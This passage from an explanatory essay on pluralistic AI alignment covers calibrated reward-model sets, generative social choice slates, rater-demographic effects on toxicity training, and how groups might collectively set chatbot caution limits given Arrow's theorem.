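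Open-ended questions were harder. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess how a hundred people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read". On a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, the average gap between the model's answers and people's answers on new questions fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of these questions, the trained model still produced none of people's answers.

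The training carried over better to more closely related topics. The *Family Feud* model also lost some of its ability to write creatively, which would be hard to predict from the training data. Matching may therefore work best in a separate model that forecasts public opinion. In a chatbot that gives advice, it raises the problem described earlier, that some users would receive dangerous answers because a few people prefer them.

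### A set of reward models that matches the votes

RLHF normally uses one reward model, but a company could train several and give each a weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that score x above y equals the share of people who prefer x to y. Three equally weighted reward models, each with the ranking of one of Ana, Ben and Chloe, meet this condition. Two-thirds of the weight favours a over b, b over c, and c over a, which no single ranking could match.

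A perfectly calibrated set also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, every reward model with positive weight must score x higher. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find such a set, even for one question with all the shares known.

A small number of models is enough for an approximate match. Suppose we draw k people at random and use their rankings as equally weighted reward models. If a share p of the population prefers x to y, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rankings, the average squared error is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. The number of rankings needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the population or the number of possible answers. This shows that a small set exists, but developers rarely have anyone's full ranking, so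 they need another way to find such a set.

Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, training each new one on the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested this on four datasets in which several people, or in one dataset several scoring models, had judged each pair of answers. Sets of two to four reward models had lower error than any single model that takes one side on each pair, and the gains levelled off at around six models. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a model that takes one side is off by at least 37 points when 63% of people prefer an answer. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 63% share, though it can't represent a cycle.

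A more serious problem is that reward models can be calibrated on pairs and still misrepresent which answers people rank first. Suppose half the population has the ranking abc and the other half cba, so every pair splits evenly. Two reward models with the rankings bac and cab also split evenly on every pair, so they are perfectly calibrated. If the company trains a chatbot on each and picks one at random for every request, users get c half the time and b, which nobody ranks first, the other half. They never get a, which half the population ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't learn from pairwise comparisons how many people rank each answer first. Developers would have to ask people to choose the best of three or more answers.

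Such a set might also contain a reward model that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and prove that developers can remove the outliers while introducing only limited error. For example, in a perfectly calibrated set, models that disagree more than five times as often as the best possible one have at most a quarter of the weight, and removing them causes a typical error of at most 25 points. But when the population is deeply divided, even the best possible reward model disagrees with many people. If it disagrees at least 20% of the time, no model can disagree more than five times as often, so none counts as an outlier under this definition.

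### A slate of statements in proportion to support

A company could publish several statements instead of training several models. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method that turned the free-text opinions of 100 participants into a slate of five statements. A language model predicts how strongly each participant would agree with a new statement and writes statements that suit a given part of the group.

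The method is meant to produce a slate of statements with *balanced justified representation*. With 100 people and five statements, each statement must represent 20 people. The slate fails if there is a level of agreement that 20 people would all reach with another statement but none of them reaches with the statement assigned to them. Suppose 80 people want the chatbot to answer in full and 20 want it to decline. The slate must then have four statements for the larger group and one for the smaller. With only three for the larger group, 20 of its members would be assigned to a statement they oppose.

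A simple procedure meets this condition if the language model predicts and writes perfectly. The procedure chooses a statement and a group of 20 people so that the lowest level of agreement within the group is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside, and repeats with everyone else. Suppose 20 people object that they would all have agreed more strongly with some other statement. When the procedure first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen that statement for them. The statement it chose instead had at least as high a minimum level of agreement in its group, so that person has no complaint under the condition.

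The rule always produces a slate and takes into account how many people hold each view. It also uses how strongly people agree, which requires that one person's rating means the same as another's. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), lets statements differ in length. It gives the example of a slate with two statements of equal length, one for an opinion and one against it. Everyone agrees with one of the two, but equal space is misleading if one opinion is more common. The balanced condition instead gives each opinion space in proportion to its support. Such a slate can inform a debate or an Overton reply, but it doesn't determine how a chatbot should act when it can do only one thing.

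### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

Even in an ordinary single model, design choices affect whose views the model reflects. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers concerned gender-related topics and came from a model without safety filters.

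People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. But members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model trained on one group's ratings therefore shouldn't be taken to express that group's view.

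Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the data:

| Choice | Effect on the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | 5.0 points better on emotional awareness |
| White instead of Black raters | 4.7 points better on emotional awareness |
| Female instead of male raters | 3.4 points better on toxicity |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | 53% larger reduction in toxicity |
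| Five-point scale instead of two options | 22% larger reduction in toxicity |

The first three rows show how safety and inclusion can conflict. A developer who kept only the raters who produced the best scores would exclude conservative, Black and male participants. But a better toxicity score is an improvement only by a particular standard of toxicity, and the ratings show that people's standards differ.

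By contrast, keeping every rating preserved minority views and reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, because a majority vote merges about three ratings of each answer into one. The training algorithm had a larger effect. Training directly on comparisons reduced toxicity about eight times as much as a reinforcement-learning method that scored groups of answers.

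### Decisions that remain shared

Even if each user gets their own answer, some choices must still be made collectively. The company has to decide what no user may obtain, how the chatbot behaves for people who never change its settings, and which views are reasonable enough to include. Overton pluralism requires a decision about where the window ends, as a calibrated set does about what counts as an outlier. If people disagree about these choices, their preferences must again be aggregated.

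Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose which settings to offer. Under option a, users can pick any level of caution. Under b, they can pick levels 3 to 5, and under c, the chatbot always declines. Ana ranks the options abc and Ben ranks them bca. Chloe still thinks partial information is the most dangerous kind, so she ranks them cab. These rankings form the same cycle as before, and Arrow's theorem applies to menus of answers just as it does to single answers.

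Henselmans, Libert and colleagues draw a broader conclusion in a 2026 manuscript, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*. In Libert and colleagues' summary, a single system cannot be fairly aligned with multiple stakeholders. The Aithos Foundation, where they work, calls the search for one universal value system "both impossible and undesirable". Libert and colleagues make an exception when all stakeholders agree and the relevant authorities permit what they want, because Sen's conflict between rights and unanimity can't then arise. But the rules for a shared chatbot matter most when stakeholders disagree. In those cases, Arrow's and Sen's theorems rule out certain combinations of guarantees, but some rules can still be much fairer than others.

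One reply is that people who disagree about values can still agree on a fair procedure. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes this view, which holds that a system may count as aligned if the process that set its aims was inclusive, transparent and fair. The paper accepts that such a process helps settle whose aims count, but argues that other sources of misalignment remain. People also have to agree on the procedure. In the earlier example with 23 voters, three reasonable voting rules picked three different levels of caution, so anyone who knew the votes could favour the rule that gave the result they wanted.

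A more practical reply is that the group can decide less together. People who can't agree on the best answer about antidepressants might still agree that the chatbot must never tell users that stopping suddenly is safe. Such a rule needs to exclude only the answers that most people find unacceptable, and users can choose among the rest. Anthropic's public exercise offers some support, since most of the proposed principles caused little disagreement.

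Possible limits may also be easier than answers to order along a line. If the group decides only the lowest level of caution that users may select, and its members' preferences about that limit are single-peaked, it can adopt the median of their favourite limits. Chloe's all-or-nothing preferences would still not be single-peaked. But if most people see the limit as a matter of degree, the group may be able to choose one by majority vote even when its rankings of the answers form a cycle.
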